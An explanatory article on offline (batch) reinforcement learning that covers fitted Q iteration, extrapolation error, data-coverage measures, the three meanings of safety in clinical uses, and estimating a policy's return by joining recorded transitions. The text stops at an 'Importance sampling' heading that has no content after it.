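# Cautious generalisation in batch reinforcement learning

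## What batch reinforcement learning is and what safety means in it

Batch reinforcement learning, which most researchers now call offline reinforcement learning, is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule for making decisions from a fixed set of past decisions and their results. These records might come from a hospital, a power grid or a robot. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a program takes an action, observes the result and adjusts, the program can't try out actions as it learns.

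No set of records covers every situation, so the program's behaviour in the rest depends on how it generalises. Most learning methods assume that an unrecorded situation resembles the recorded ones around it. Cautious generalisation treats an unrecorded situation as possibly bad and prefers courses of action that the records support. Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues use the phrase in *Dynamic Treatment Regimes using Reinforcement Learning* for an algorithm that avoids a medical treatment wherever the clinical data are too sparse to generalise from safely.

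### Treatment records as a decision problem

Ernst, Stan and colleagues (2006), in *Clinical data based optimal STI strategies for HIV*, asked whether a program could work out from patient records when to switch two types of antiretroviral drug on and off. Doctors were then studying planned interruptions of HIV treatment, an idea medicine has since dropped, and the patients were simulated with a set of differential equations. The example still shows clearly what the data in batch reinforcement learning look like.

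Every five days the simulated clinic measures six quantities, which together form the state: the healthy and infected cells of two types, the free virus particles, and the immune cells that attack the virus. The action is the choice of treatment for the next five days: both drugs, either one alone, or neither. The reward for each step is a number that rises with the immune response and falls with the amount of virus and with drug use. A transition is the record of one step, consisting of the state, the action, the reward and the state five days later. Thirty patients followed for 1,000 days give 6,000 transitions.

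A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the behaviour policy is the one that produced the records. For the first thirty patients, the behaviour policy was to choose drugs at random. The return is the sum of the rewards over the horizon, which is the number of steps counted. The HIV study used an infinite horizon and multiplied each reward by 0.98 for every step of delay, so a reward one year away counts for about a quarter as much as an immediate one.

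The sum of rewards matters more than any single reward. With the study's weights, one step for an untreated patient in the chronic unhealthy state gives a reward of about 17,600. Giving both drugs lowers it to about 7,600, because the penalty for drug use is immediate and the benefit comes later. In the healthy equilibrium, where the immune system controls the virus without drugs, one step gives about 353 million. A policy that chose actions by the next reward alone would never treat anyone and so would never reach that state through treatment. The Q-function takes later rewards into account, since Q(x, u) is the expected return of taking action u in state x and following a given policy afterwards.

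### The formal setting

Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues, in *Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning based on the Synthesis of Artificial Trajectories*, write the problem as follows. A system moves through T steps according to

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t), \qquad r_t = \rho(x_t, u_t, w_t),$$

where f is the dynamics, ρ the reward function and w a random disturbance, which drops out if the system is deterministic. A policy h has the expected return

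$$J^h(x_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \rho(x_t, h(t, x_t), w_t)\right].$$

The task is to find a policy with a high return when f, ρ and the distribution of w are all unknown, which also rules out simulating the system. In their place stand n recorded transitions,

$$F_n = \{(x^l, u^l, r^l, y^l)\}_{l=1}^{n},$$

with y the state that followed. (The HIV study was slightly easier, since its algorithm had the reward formula and lacked only f.) The transitions may come from one long history or from many unrelated fragments, a freedom that methods based on artificial trajectories exploit by joining fragments end to end.

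The notation makes the strong assumption that the recorded state contains everything that matters for what happens next. Clinical records often leave some of this out. Fonteneau (2011), in *Contributions to Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, lists noise, missing entries, partial observation and confounding among the field's unsolved problems. If doctors gave the stronger drug to patients who looked worse, and nobody wrote down how the patients looked, the drug will seem harmful in the records, and collecting more data of the same kind would not help.

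### Fitted Q iteration

Fitted Q iteration is the usual baseline for cautious methods. Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel combined it with regression trees in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (2005). The algorithm replaces the control problem with a series of ordinary regressions, each of which predicts a number from a state and an action.

The procedure starts from an estimate Q̂₀ that equals zero everywhere. In round N it computes a target for every transition in the file,

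$$o^l = r^l + \gamma \max_{u} \hat{Q}_{N-1}(y^l, u),$$

that is, the recorded reward plus the discounted value (γ is the discount factor, 0.98 above) of the best action in the next state, as the previous round estimated it. A regression then takes the pairs (xˡ, uˡ) as inputs and the targets as outputs, and its result is Q̂_N. The transitions never change from round to round; only the targets do. After the last round the policy takes the greedy action in each state, the u with the highest Q̂_N(x, u). For a finite horizon, Fonteneau describes a version that keeps the estimates from all T rounds and uses, at time t, the one for the T − t steps that remain.

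In the HIV case, the first round's targets are just the rewards, so a policy that was greedy with respect to them would withhold the drugs from every patient. The second round covers ten days. Ernst and his co-authors ran 400 rounds, which cover 2,000 days. From 60,000 transitions, the algorithm computed a strategy that treated a simulated patient for about 380 days, with some breaks, then stopped both drugs permanently and left the immune system to control the infection.

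The 60,000 transitions behind that result, however, came from ten successive groups of thirty patients, and from the second group on, the latest computed strategy chose the drugs 85% of the time. The algorithm therefore received nine rounds of data on the effects of its own recommendations, feedback that isn't available to someone who has only a fixed dataset.

Stopping after N rounds lowers the return by at most 2γᴺB/(1 − γ)², where B is the largest possible single reward. With γ = 0.98 and 400 rounds, this bound is about 1.5B, which is small compared with the maximum possible return of 50B. However, Ernst and colleagues point out in a footnote to the 2005 paper that the bound applies to the exact Q-functions. It limits the error that more computing would remove, but not the error from having too few records.

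That second error enters through the maximum in the target, which is taken over all actions, including those that nobody took near the state yˡ. The regression still estimates values for these actions, and if an estimate is too high, it can become the maximum and carry over into the next round. The literature calls this extrapolation error.

### From "batch" to "offline"

Fonteneau and colleagues trace the field to least-squares temporal difference learning, which estimates the return of a given policy by linear regression. Bradtke and Barto, and later Boyan, worked on this method, and Lagoudakis and Parr extended it to improve policies. A second line of work began with Gordon's fitted value iteration, which used repeated regression but required a complete model of the system. In 2002, Ormoneit and Sen replaced the model with recorded transitions and used kernel averages for the regression.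 Ernst and colleagues described an algorithm that works with any regression method, then named it fitted Q iteration in their 2005 paper, where they tested it with ensembles of regression trees. Fonteneau credits the 2005 paper with coining the term "batch mode reinforcement learning".

Much of the early theory assumed good data. In *Fitted Q-iteration in continuous action-space MDPs*, Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2007) proved what they believed to be the first finite-time error bounds for value-based methods with continuous states and actions. The bounds assume that the method learns from a "sufficiently rich" recorded trajectory. In practice, it is hard to know whether a given hospital's records are rich enough.

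The name changed from "batch" to "offline" because "batch" also describes algorithms that use a chunk of data, update, and then fetch another chunk. In 2012, Lange, Gabel and Riedmiller had to distinguish "pure" from "growing" batch learning. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) chose "offline" in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* to avoid the confusion, though Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) had already used it in *Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* as another name for the single-batch setting.

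### Filling the gaps between records

Dividing each of the six HIV measurements into ten intervals gives a state space of a million cells, and the four drug choices bring the number of cell-drug combinations to four million. Six thousand transitions can cover at most 0.15% of these combinations. A function approximator, such as an ensemble of regression trees or a neural network, has to estimate values for the rest, because the policy needs an action for whatever state a patient is in.

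The way a function approximator generalises has little to do with safety. A regression tree divides the space into regions and predicts, throughout each region, the average target of the records inside it. A state at the edge of a region, far from any record, therefore gets the same value as one surrounded by records. Trees keep the estimates from growing without limit, which some other regression methods fail to do. But Fonteneau and colleagues note that in a deterministic system, a policy computed through a function approximator may fail to reproduce a perfect run from the starting state even when the records contain one, whereas plain imitation would reproduce it.

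To say anything certain about a gap one needs an assumption about how fast things can change across it. A Lipschitz constant is a limit of that kind. The dynamics and the reward function have Lipschitz constants L_f and L_ρ if, for every action u and any two states x and x′,

$$\|f(x,u) - f(x',u)\| \le L_f \|x - x'\|, \qquad |\rho(x,u) - \rho(x',u)| \le L_\rho \|x - x'\|.$$

Suppose L_ρ is 2, and the nearest record with the same action is at distance 0.5 and has a reward of 10. The reward at the new state then lies between 9 and 11, and a cautious method uses the lower bound, 9.

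Sample dispersion measures how large the gaps get. It is the radius of the largest region of the state space without a recorded transition, and Fonteneau and colleagues, who call it sample sparsity, take the worst case over actions:

$$\alpha^* = \max_{a} \; \sup_{x'} \; \min_{l:\,u^l = a} \|x^l - x'\|.$$

Random systems use a variant called the k-dispersion: the smallest radius at which every ball in the space of states and actions contains at least k records. The product L_ρα* limits the error in any single reward taken from the nearest record. In six dimensions, halving the dispersion takes roughly 64 times as many records, even if they are evenly spread.

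The weak point is the Lipschitz constants. Fonteneau concedes that Lipschitz assumptions are often too restrictive, since any system whose behaviour jumps at a threshold violates them. Two records can prove that a proposed constant is too small, but no finite number of records can prove that it is large enough, so certainty about how the system behaves between recorded points has to come from outside the data.

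### Where the danger goes

In medicine, a program that learns from records doesn't have to experiment on patients. *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* gives the example of insulin, where a program that learns by trial and error may prescribe too high a dose and cause dangerous hypoglycaemia. Levine and colleagues rule out letting a partly trained policy treat patients.

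But the experiments also corrected mistakes. If a program overrates a drug and can try it, the bad result lowers its estimate. Without that correction, a program working from a file keeps the estimate, and its greedy policy chooses the drug whenever the situation arises, so the estimate is first tested on a patient. Copying the recorded decisions would avoid much of this, but it would leave little reason to compute a policy, since a policy has to differ from the records to do better than them.

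Mistakes can compound even when a policy only copies the actions in its data. Levine and colleagues consider an imitator whose training data give the correct action for every recorded state, and which errs with probability ε on states like those. One mistake can lead to an unfamiliar state, where more mistakes follow, so the best possible bound on expected mistakes over T steps grows with T²ε. If the imitator could also collect correct actions for the states it reaches itself, the bound would grow with Tε. For 200 decisions and an error rate of 1%, ignoring constants, the first bound is 400 mistakes and the second is 2. The first is uninformative because 200 decisions can contain at most 200 mistakes.

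Few researchers have studied what happens after deployment. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning and found that three had tested their policies in a prospective human trial.

### Three meanings of safety

Researchers use "safe" for at least three properties of a policy, and having one of them does not imply the others.

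One meaning of safety is a guaranteed minimum return, a number below which the return cannot fall if the assumptions hold. Fonteneau and colleagues argue that in many applications this guarantee matters more than being close to optimal. In a deterministic system, the guarantee is a lower bound on the return. With random disturbances, even a good policy can have a low return on some runs, so they define a risk-sensitive return. It equals minus infinity if the probability of a return below some level b exceeds a tolerance c, and the expected return otherwise.

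A hospital may care more about how a new policy compares with what it already does. Safety then means a return no worse than that of the baseline policy, the one now in use. Researchers call this aim safe policy improvement. Laroche and Tachet des Combes start from a related concern, that when a fixed policy collects each new batch of data, a bad policy would be unacceptable because it would stay in use until the batch was complete. A guaranteed minimum return is not enough to show that a new policy is at least as good as the baseline. If the new policy has a certified return of at least 60 and current practice achieves 80, switching may still be a mistake even though the certificate is valid. Matching the baseline doesn't guarantee a good return either, since a policy that copies poor practice also meets that standard.

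The remaining meaning of safety is avoiding specified harmful states, whatever the return. In a simulated diabetes trial by Frost and colleagues, an episode ended early if blood glucose fell below 10 or rose above 600 mg/dL, and they reported the share of such episodes separately from the reward. *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes work by Kim and colleagues on drugs that can damage the kidneys. That work explicitly models eight terminal outcomes, including septic shock.

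A separate check of this kind is needed because a return is a sum, so a large enough gain in one place can offset a disaster in another. The HIV reward counts virus, drugs and the immune response. It has no term for the patient's healthy T-cells, so anyone who wanted to keep that count above a minimum would have to add a separate constraint.

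## Finding where the data run out

A hospital has to rely on estimated returns for whichever kind of safety it wants from a policy, and these estimates are least reliable where records are few. Fitted Q iteration does not indicate which estimates are unreliable, and its greedy policy tends to choose actions whose values are overestimated.

### How one bad estimate spreads

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) shows the problem with only two records. Its example is a system with two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₀ and a₁. Taking a₁ in s₀ gives a reward of 1 and leads to s₁. In s₁ neither action gives a reward, but a₀ leads back to s₀ while a₁ leaves the system in s₁. The best policy therefore takes a₁ in s₀ and a₀ in s₁. With a discount factor of 0.98, its return from s₀ is 1/(1 − 0.98²), or about 25.3. The data set holds one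 record of each of these two moves.

Suppose fitted Q iteration uses a separate regression for each action. With one record per action, each regression can only predict the same value in both states. After round 1 the value of a₁ is 1, even in s₁, where it was never tried. In round 2 the target for the record in s₀ is its reward plus the discounted best value in s₁. That value should be 0, since no action in s₁ earns anything with one step left, but the maximum uses the unfounded estimate of 1 for a₁, so the target becomes 1.98. The regression then assigns 1.98 to a₁ in both states, round 3 gives 2.94, and the estimates climb towards 50, about twice the best possible return. The resulting policy takes a₁ everywhere, so it collects a single reward of 1 and then stays in s₁ forever.

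Only trying a₁ in s₁ would correct the estimate. Neither of the two records can contradict it, however many rounds the algorithm runs.

In this example the regression makes a systematic mistake, but errors that average out to zero also cause trouble once the algorithm takes a maximum over them. Suppose four drug choices all have a true value of 10, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. No single estimate is biased. The highest of the four is 9 only if all four are too low, which has a probability of 1/16, and otherwise it is 11. Its average is

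$$\tfrac{15}{16}\times 11 + \tfrac{1}{16}\times 9 = 10.875.$$

If every round makes fresh errors of this size, the excess builds up towards 0.98 × 0.875/(1 − 0.98), or about 43.

Programs that learn by trial and error have this bias too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a fixed dataset adds a second difficulty, because the action with the highest estimate may also lie outside the data. Estimates for such actions tend to have larger errors, as *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues, and larger errors win the maximum more often. If a well-recorded drug has an estimate of exactly 10, and a rarely used drug has a true value of 8 but an error of 3 in either direction, the policy will choose the worse drug half the time. (Engineers who minimise costs instead of maximising rewards see the same error as values that are too low, as *Survey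 and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes.)

Missing records are only one cause of extrapolation error. Fujimoto and his co-authors also list having too few records of chance outcomes to estimate their frequencies correctly, and training that fits common records more closely than rare ones. Giving rare records more weight can help with uneven fitting but not with missing records, because no weighting can reconstruct a state and action that the file doesn't contain, as *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) also stresses.

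### The hopping robot

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters for neural networks. Their main test used Hopper-v1, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, an algorithm that trains one network to estimate the Q-function and another to choose actions. One DDPG agent produced the data by controlling the robot. A second agent learned from those data and controlled the robot only when the researchers measured its performance.

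They built three datasets. For "final buffer", they trained an agent for a million steps with strong random noise added to its actions, and kept every transition, so that the data would cover many states and actions. For "concurrent", they trained the two agents side by side for a million steps, with weaker noise, on the same growing store of transitions. For "imitation", they collected a million transitions of expert behaviour from a fully trained agent.

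On all three datasets the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had produced the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The concurrent result is the hardest to explain away, because both agents had the same algorithm and the same data, yet there was a large gap in every trial. On the expert data, the offline agent soon began to take actions that the expert had not taken, its estimates of their value rose sharply, and it failed to learn the task. Copying the expert worked better on that dataset than any reinforcement learning method in the comparison, so the data did contain the information needed for the task.

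### What later work changed

*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) reports the same failure on several Atari games. When all the data came from a single policy, the standard algorithms did worse than that policy.

Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) reported much more hopeful results in another Atari study, *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They recorded everything that agents using DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning, did while learning 60 games. Each training run produced 50 million transitions, from policies that ranged from beginner to skilled. Offline DQN with its original settings beat the fully trained online agent on only 17 games. With a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network's weights) it won on 41, and a new algorithm that mixes many value estimates won on 49.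 None of these methods kept the policy close to the data.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to the size and diversity of the data and to the choice of algorithm. They also found that TD3, a successor to DDPG, did well on a rebuilt dataset like "final buffer", so the 2018 results partly reflect a weakness of DDPG. But with a random 1% of the Atari data, still about 500,000 transitions per run, performance collapsed. They also tested the policies in the real games during training and reported the best score, because performance began to fall after a certain amount of training. A hospital that has only recorded data cannot choose when to stop training this way.

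Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) provide the best evidence on the cause in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They repeated the concurrent experiment on 57 Atari games and found that the passive agent, which never acts, generally failed to learn properly from data that were good enough for its active twin. When they trained the passive agent on the active agent's targets, the overestimation disappeared, but most of the performance gap remained. The passive agent also failed when it learned from complete observed returns, which contain no estimated values. Copying errors backwards therefore worsens the failure but isn't its root cause. Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the failure to how the network generalises to actions that are rare in the data.

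The two-state example behaves the same way, and it shows that a Q-function can be correct for every recorded move and still produce a bad policy. Fujimoto and colleagues wrote the example for a kernel method that takes the maximum only over recorded actions. The method learns the correct values for both recorded moves, about 25.3 and 24.7, but it also applies the 25.3 to a₁ in s₁, so its policy gets stuck as before.

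Ostrovski and colleagues also started the passive agent as an exact copy of a trained agent and then trained it on that agent's play. Its performance fell quickly in all but the easiest games. Giving it a larger store of the other agent's data mostly just delayed the decline. But when 10 to 20% of its data came from its own actions, the gap between the two agents shrank substantially, and at 50% it vanished.

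Researchers still accept the original diagnosis. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) gives the same reason for keeping policies near the recorded actions, which is that extrapolated values spread through the updates.

### Measuring coverage

Sample dispersion, the radius of the largest region without a record, is the most demanding measure of coverage. An analyst can compute or at least approximate it from the dataset alone, after choosing a scale for each measurement. Fonteneau, Ernst and colleagues explain in *Min Max Generalization for Two-Stage Deterministic Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (2012) that guarantees weaken as dispersion grows because a policy may steer the system into an empty region, where the function approximator predicts good results but the real system may behave very badly.

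Dispersion becomes hopeless in many dimensions, and a volume calculation shows why. Scale each of d measurements to run from 0 to 1. If the dispersion is α, balls of radius α around the n records of an action must fill the whole unit cube, so

$$n\,V_d\,\alpha^d \ge 1, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \alpha \ge \left(\frac{1}{n V_d}\right)^{1/d},$$

where V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The HIV file had six measurements and 6,000 transitions, or 1,500 for each drug choice if all four were equally common. Its dispersion is then at least 0.22, however well the records are spread. Ten times as many records lower this limit only to 0.15. With 100 measurements and a million records per action, the limit is about 2.17, more than twice the full range of any measurement, and a thousand times more data brings it down to 2.02. No one will collect their way out of that. Dispersion also counts every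 empty corner of the space, including those that no sensible policy would ever reach.

If there are only a few distinct states, the analyst can simply count how often each action occurs in each of them. Fujimoto and colleagues show exactly what these counts determine. Q-learning on a fixed file finds the best policy for a substitute system, in which p̂(y | x, u), the probability of moving from x to y under action u, is the observed frequency. An action without a record ends the episode there, with whatever value the algorithm started from. For a policy h, the gap ε between its true value and its value in the substitute system satisfies

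$$\varepsilon(x,u) = \sum_y \big[p(y|x,u) - \hat p(y|x,u)\big]\big[r(x,u,y) + \gamma \hat Q^h(y,h(y))\big] + \gamma \sum_y p(y|x,u)\,\varepsilon(y,h(y)).$$

The first sum is the error made at this step, and the second carries back the errors from later steps. The gap is zero for every possible reward function only if the observed frequencies exactly match the true probabilities everywhere the policy leads. One record of each move is enough if the system is deterministic, but even a fairly large number of records can be misleading if it is random. For example, a complication with a probability of 10% is missing from 20 independent records about 12% of the time.

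Density ratios compare how often a policy would visit a state and action with how often that pair appears in the data:

$$C(h) = \max_{x,u} \frac{d^h(x,u)}{\mu(x,u)},$$

where d^h is the share of visits under policy h and μ the share in the data. If a treatment plan spends 10% of its time in a situation that makes up 0.1% of the records, the ratio is at least 100, and if the situation is missing from the data it is infinite. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, note that existing proofs usually assume a limit on the highest such ratio over all policies, which Munos introduced in 2003 as the concentrability coefficient. An analyst can rarely compute it, since d^h depends on the unknown dynamics. In practice it is an assumption.

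Which policies the data have to cover also matters a great deal. In the two-state example, the two records cover the best policy almost perfectly, with a ratio of about 1, but the ratio over all policies is infinite because some policies take a₁ in s₁. Fitted Q iteration failed there even though the records covered the best policy, which a method restricted to recorded actions would have found. In a hospital, covering all policies would require records of dangerous treatments, whereas covering one good policy only requires that doctors have sometimes made each of the right choices. This weaker coverage becomes useful when the method is cautious about actions missing from the records.

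### When good coverage is not enough

One might hope that with broad coverage and the right kind of function approximator, a reasonable number of records would do. Wang and colleagues prove that this isn't so in general. They describe each state and action by a list of d numbers, its features φ(x, u), and assume that for every policy the true Q-function is an exact weighted sum of these features. They also assume that the data cover all directions in the space of features as evenly as possible. (Formally, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ is 1/d, the maximum when no φ is longer than 1.) With a horizon of one step this is ordinary linear regression, and it works well. Over T steps, any algorithm needs on the order of

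$$(d/2)^T$$

samples in the worst case to estimate a policy's return to within a constant error with 90% probability. With 20 features and 10 steps that is ten billion.

The proof uses a small system. Each step has d/2 ordinary states, which the data cover evenly, and one special state, which the data never include. The special state's features are a mixture of the ordinary states' features, so it counts as covered in the linear sense, but its value is √(d/2) times theirs. The policy under evaluation visits only the special states, so the only evidence about its return is the reward in the ordinary states at the last step, which is randomly +1 or −1. The policy's return is 0 if this reward averages 0, and 1 if it averages (d/2)^(−T/2), because the factor √(d/2) applies once for each of the T steps. With 20 features and 10 steps, the algorithm has to distinguish an average of 0 from an average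 of 0.00001, which takes ten billion samples of the reward.

Finding a good policy is equally hard. Wang and colleagues add a first step in which the agent chooses between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and entering this system. To choose well, the agent must know whether the system is worth 0 or 1.

The paper gives two conditions that avoid this problem, though neither is easy to check from a dataset. The first is that the data resemble what the policy itself would encounter. A number C_h, at least 1, measures the mismatch at each step, and the paper's upper bound on the squared error contains the product of these numbers over all steps. Over 50 steps, a C_h of 1.1 multiplies the bound by about 117, and a C_h of 2 multiplies it by about 10¹⁵. The second is a stronger condition on the features, called policy completeness: if any weighted sum of features describes the values at the next step,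 another weighted sum must exactly describe the values one step earlier. With policy completeness and good feature coverage, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially.

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) prove in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* that a bounded concentrability coefficient, which limits density ratios, is also insufficient if we know only that the function approximator can represent the true values. The theorems show that a good coverage score is not a guarantee, but they describe worst cases, and the Atari results suggest that many real tasks are much easier.

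### Signs of extrapolation

An analyst can still look for symptoms after training, most obviously a predicted return that is too high. A prediction above the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γ is certainly wrong, and one far above every return in the file needs an explanation. The second check is more useful in the two-state example, because the estimate approaches the upper limit of 50 without exceeding it.

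Value estimates that keep rising during training are another warning sign, and in the Atari benchmark the best-performing algorithms also had stable values. But stable values are only weak evidence that an agent has learned well, because Ostrovski and colleagues saw strong and growing overestimates in only about 12 of their 57 games, while the passive agent failed in far more.

With continuous actions, such as a dose or the force of a motor, a useful check is whether the policy keeps choosing extremes. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) compares the average size of recorded actions, around 0.6 to 0.8 of the maximum, with that of the actions that have the highest estimated value. The highest-valued actions almost always lay at the edge of the allowed range. No data constrain the Q-function beyond the recorded actions, so if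 it slopes upwards at the most extreme recorded action, it may keep rising to the limit. Layer normalisation, a common way of stabilising neural networks, did not fix this.

Disagreement between networks is a subtler sign that the data have run out. Ostrovski and colleagues' active and passive agents gave similar values to the actions that the active agent usually took, but on average they preferred different actions in more than 75% of states. Someone with only a fixed dataset can train the same algorithm twice from different starting weights and compare the two policies. Where the policies differ, the data probably don't determine which action is better, though two networks can also make the same mistake.

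The most direct check is to count the recorded states where the policy's action has no similar record nearby. In the two-state example, this flags s₁.

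## Estimating a policy's return by joining recorded transitions

Even when the dataset contains similar records for every action a policy would take, the analyst still has to estimate the policy's return. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation when the data come from a different policy.

With a simulator, the analyst could run the policy from the starting state x₀ p times and average the returns. This Monte Carlo estimate is correct on average, and its variance is σ²/p, where σ² is the variance of the return from a single run. An analyst who has only recorded transitions can't do this, so Fonteneau and colleagues replace the simulated runs with artificial trajectories, made by joining recorded transitions end to end in an order nobody observed. They call the method model-free Monte Carlo.

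### Building the trajectories

The algorithm starts at x₀ and computes the policy's action there. It then searches the file for the transition whose state and action are nearest to this pair, using the distance

$$\Delta\big((x,u),(x',u')\big) = \|x - x'\| + \|u - u'\|.$$

It records that transition's reward, jumps to the state in which the transition ended, and deletes the transition from the file. It repeats this from the new state until the trajectory has T steps, then goes back to x₀ and builds the next trajectory from the transitions that are left. The estimate is the average return of the p trajectories,

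$$M^h_p(F_n, x_0) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r^{\,l^i_t},$$

where $l^i_t$ is the number of the transition at step t of trajectory i.

Suppose the state and the action are single numbers, the policy is u = −x/2, and the starting state is −0.5, so the first action is 0.25. If the nearest transition has state −0.48 and action 0.26, the distance is 0.03. If that transition ended in state −0.34, the next step is to find a transition near state −0.34 and action 0.17. The computing time grows only in proportion to n, p and T. The method doesn't require complete histories or knowledge of how the behaviour policy chose its actions.

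The algorithm deletes each transition after using it because each record contains only one draw of the random disturbance. If a patient responded unusually well on one recorded day, a trajectory that passed through that record five times would count that response five times. If every trajectory could use the whole file, all p trajectories would be identical, because they start in the same state and the algorithm would pick the same nearest record at each step. Without reuse, each step has its own independent disturbance, as in a real run. The algorithm also chooses each record only by its state and action, so the choice isn't biased towards good outcomes. Because no transition is reused, the file must contain at least pT transitions.

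### How wrong the estimate can be

The bias comes from the jumps. Fonteneau and colleagues bound it by assuming Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, the reward function and the policy (L_f, L_ρ and L_h), here for changes in both the state and the action. A jump of size δ changes the reward at that step by at most L_ρδ and the next state by at most L_fδ. The policy reacts to the changed state, which changes the action by up to L_h times as much. The difference can therefore grow by a factor of L_f(1 + L_h) at every later step. Adding up the effects of all T jumps gives

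$$\big|J^h(x_0) - \mathbb{E}[M^h_p]\big| \le C\,\alpha_{pT}, \qquad C = L_\rho \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\sum_{i=0}^{T-t-1}\big(L_f(1+L_h)\big)^i.$$

Here α_pT is the k-dispersion for k = pT. It limits every jump because each ball of that radius holds at least pT records and the algorithm has used at most pT − 1 before any search, so at least one is still available. For the variance, the bound is

$$\mathrm{Var}(M^h_p) \le \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{p}} + 2C\,\alpha_{pT}\right)^2.$$

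The term σ/√p is the noise that would remain even with a real simulator. Using more trajectories reduces this noise but also uses up nearby records, so later trajectories must make longer jumps and α_pT rises. The best p balances noise against bias, and a larger file allows a larger p.

Both results assume that the recorded states and actions are fixed before the disturbances occur. This is only approximately true of a patient's history, since each recorded state is the outcome of the previous treatment.

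### Tests on a small system

Fonteneau and colleagues tested the estimator on a system with one state variable and one action, both between −1 and 1:

$$x_{t+1} = \sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}(x_t+u_t+w_t)\right), \qquad r_t = \tfrac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(x_t^2+u_t^2)/2} + w_t.$$

The disturbance w was uniform between −0.05 and 0.05, the horizon was 15 steps, and the policy was −x/2 from a starting state of −0.5. First they built ten trajectories from files of 100 to 10,000 transitions, spread evenly over the space, and repeated this with 50 random files of each size. The estimates approached the true return as the files grew, and came to resemble those of ordinary Monte Carlo with ten simulated runs. (The smallest file is odd, because ten trajectories of 15 steps need 150 transitions and it had 100.)

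They then kept the file at 10,000 transitions and raised p from 1 to 100. The bias was small at first and then grew. Beyond a certain p the estimates got worse, while those from the simulator kept improving. The bounds predict this pattern. On this grid, going from 1 to 100 trajectories raises α_pT from about 0.12 to 1.12, in a space that is only 2 wide in each direction.

The theorem correctly shows what makes the estimate better or worse, but its bound is too loose to indicate the size of the error here. For this system L_f is π/2, L_h is 1/2 and L_ρ is about 0.097, which makes C about 47,000. With ten trajectories and 10,000 transitions, the bias bound is about 17,000, while the expected return can't exceed 2.4. The bound is so large because it assumes that a change in the state and the policy's reaction to it push the system the same way, so that differences grow by a factor of about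 2.36 per step. Under the policy −x/2, the reaction cancels half of the change, and differences shrink by at least a fifth per step.

### Artificial trajectories inside fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation is the version of fitted Q iteration that estimates the return of a given policy. It replaces the maximum in the target with the value of the policy's own action, so the target for a transition is

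$$o^l = r^l + \hat{Q}_{T-t-1}\big(y^l, h(t+1, y^l)\big).$$

Removing the maximum over actions removes the bias towards overestimated ones. The regression must still estimate values between recorded transitions, and Fonteneau and colleagues show that some common regressions do this by building artificial trajectories.

If the regression predicts the average target of the k nearest records, the value at the start is an average over k records of the reward plus the value at the state where each record ended. Each of those values is also an average over k records, and so on for T steps. The estimate is therefore the average return of k^T artificial trajectories, in which no jump is longer than the k-dispersion. With k = 10 and T = 5, there are 100,000 trajectories, so if the file has only 100 transitions, the trajectories must reuse the same records many times.

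Kernel regression, which gives nearer records more weight, works the same way. Its estimate is a weighted sum over all n^T possible artificial trajectories, where each trajectory's weight is the product of the weights of its jumps. Fonteneau and colleagues extend this to regression trees and suggest it may hold for other methods that predict by averaging.

This view explains the failure in the two-state example. To evaluate the policy that always takes a₁, one-nearest-neighbour regression with a separate fit for each action uses the record of a₁ in s₀, which gives a reward of 1 and ends in s₁. The nearest record of a₁ from s₁ is that same record, so the artificial trajectory jumps back to s₀ and collects the reward again at every step. Model-free Monte Carlo could use the record only once, but it would still have to fill the gap with another record, and it does not flag long jumps. In deterministic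 systems, subtracting a penalty for each jump from the artificial trajectory's return gives a lower bound on the policy's return.

Fonteneau and colleagues compared the two estimators on the sine system with a horizon of 5 and files of 100 random transitions, using 1,000 files for each setting. They tried every k from 1 to 100 and every p from 1 to 20, the most that 100 transitions allow. Model-free Monte Carlo with 1 to 4 trajectories had a lower mean squared error than the nearest-neighbour method with any k. Its bias rose faster with p than the nearest-neighbour method's bias rose with k, but its variance was lower whenever p equalled k, probably because reusing transitions makes the nearest-neighbour trajectories depend on one another. This is one tiny problem with a smooth system, so we can learn little from it about the neural networks that most people now use for fitted Q evaluation.

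### Counting bad runs

Because the method produces p separate returns, it can also estimate the risk-sensitive return, which rules out a policy whose return is too likely to fall below b. Fonteneau and colleagues estimate this probability as the share of artificial trajectories with returns below b. They reject the policy if the share exceeds the tolerance c and otherwise score it by its average return.

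They define this test but don't try it out, and it is weak when p is small. If a policy has a 10% chance of a disastrous return, ten independent trajectories will include no disaster about 35% of the time, and the policy will pass. A hundred trajectories would almost certainly include one, but they need ten times as many transitions and therefore longer jumps. Increasing p doesn't help if the recorded transitions don't include the disaster.

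### Importance sampling

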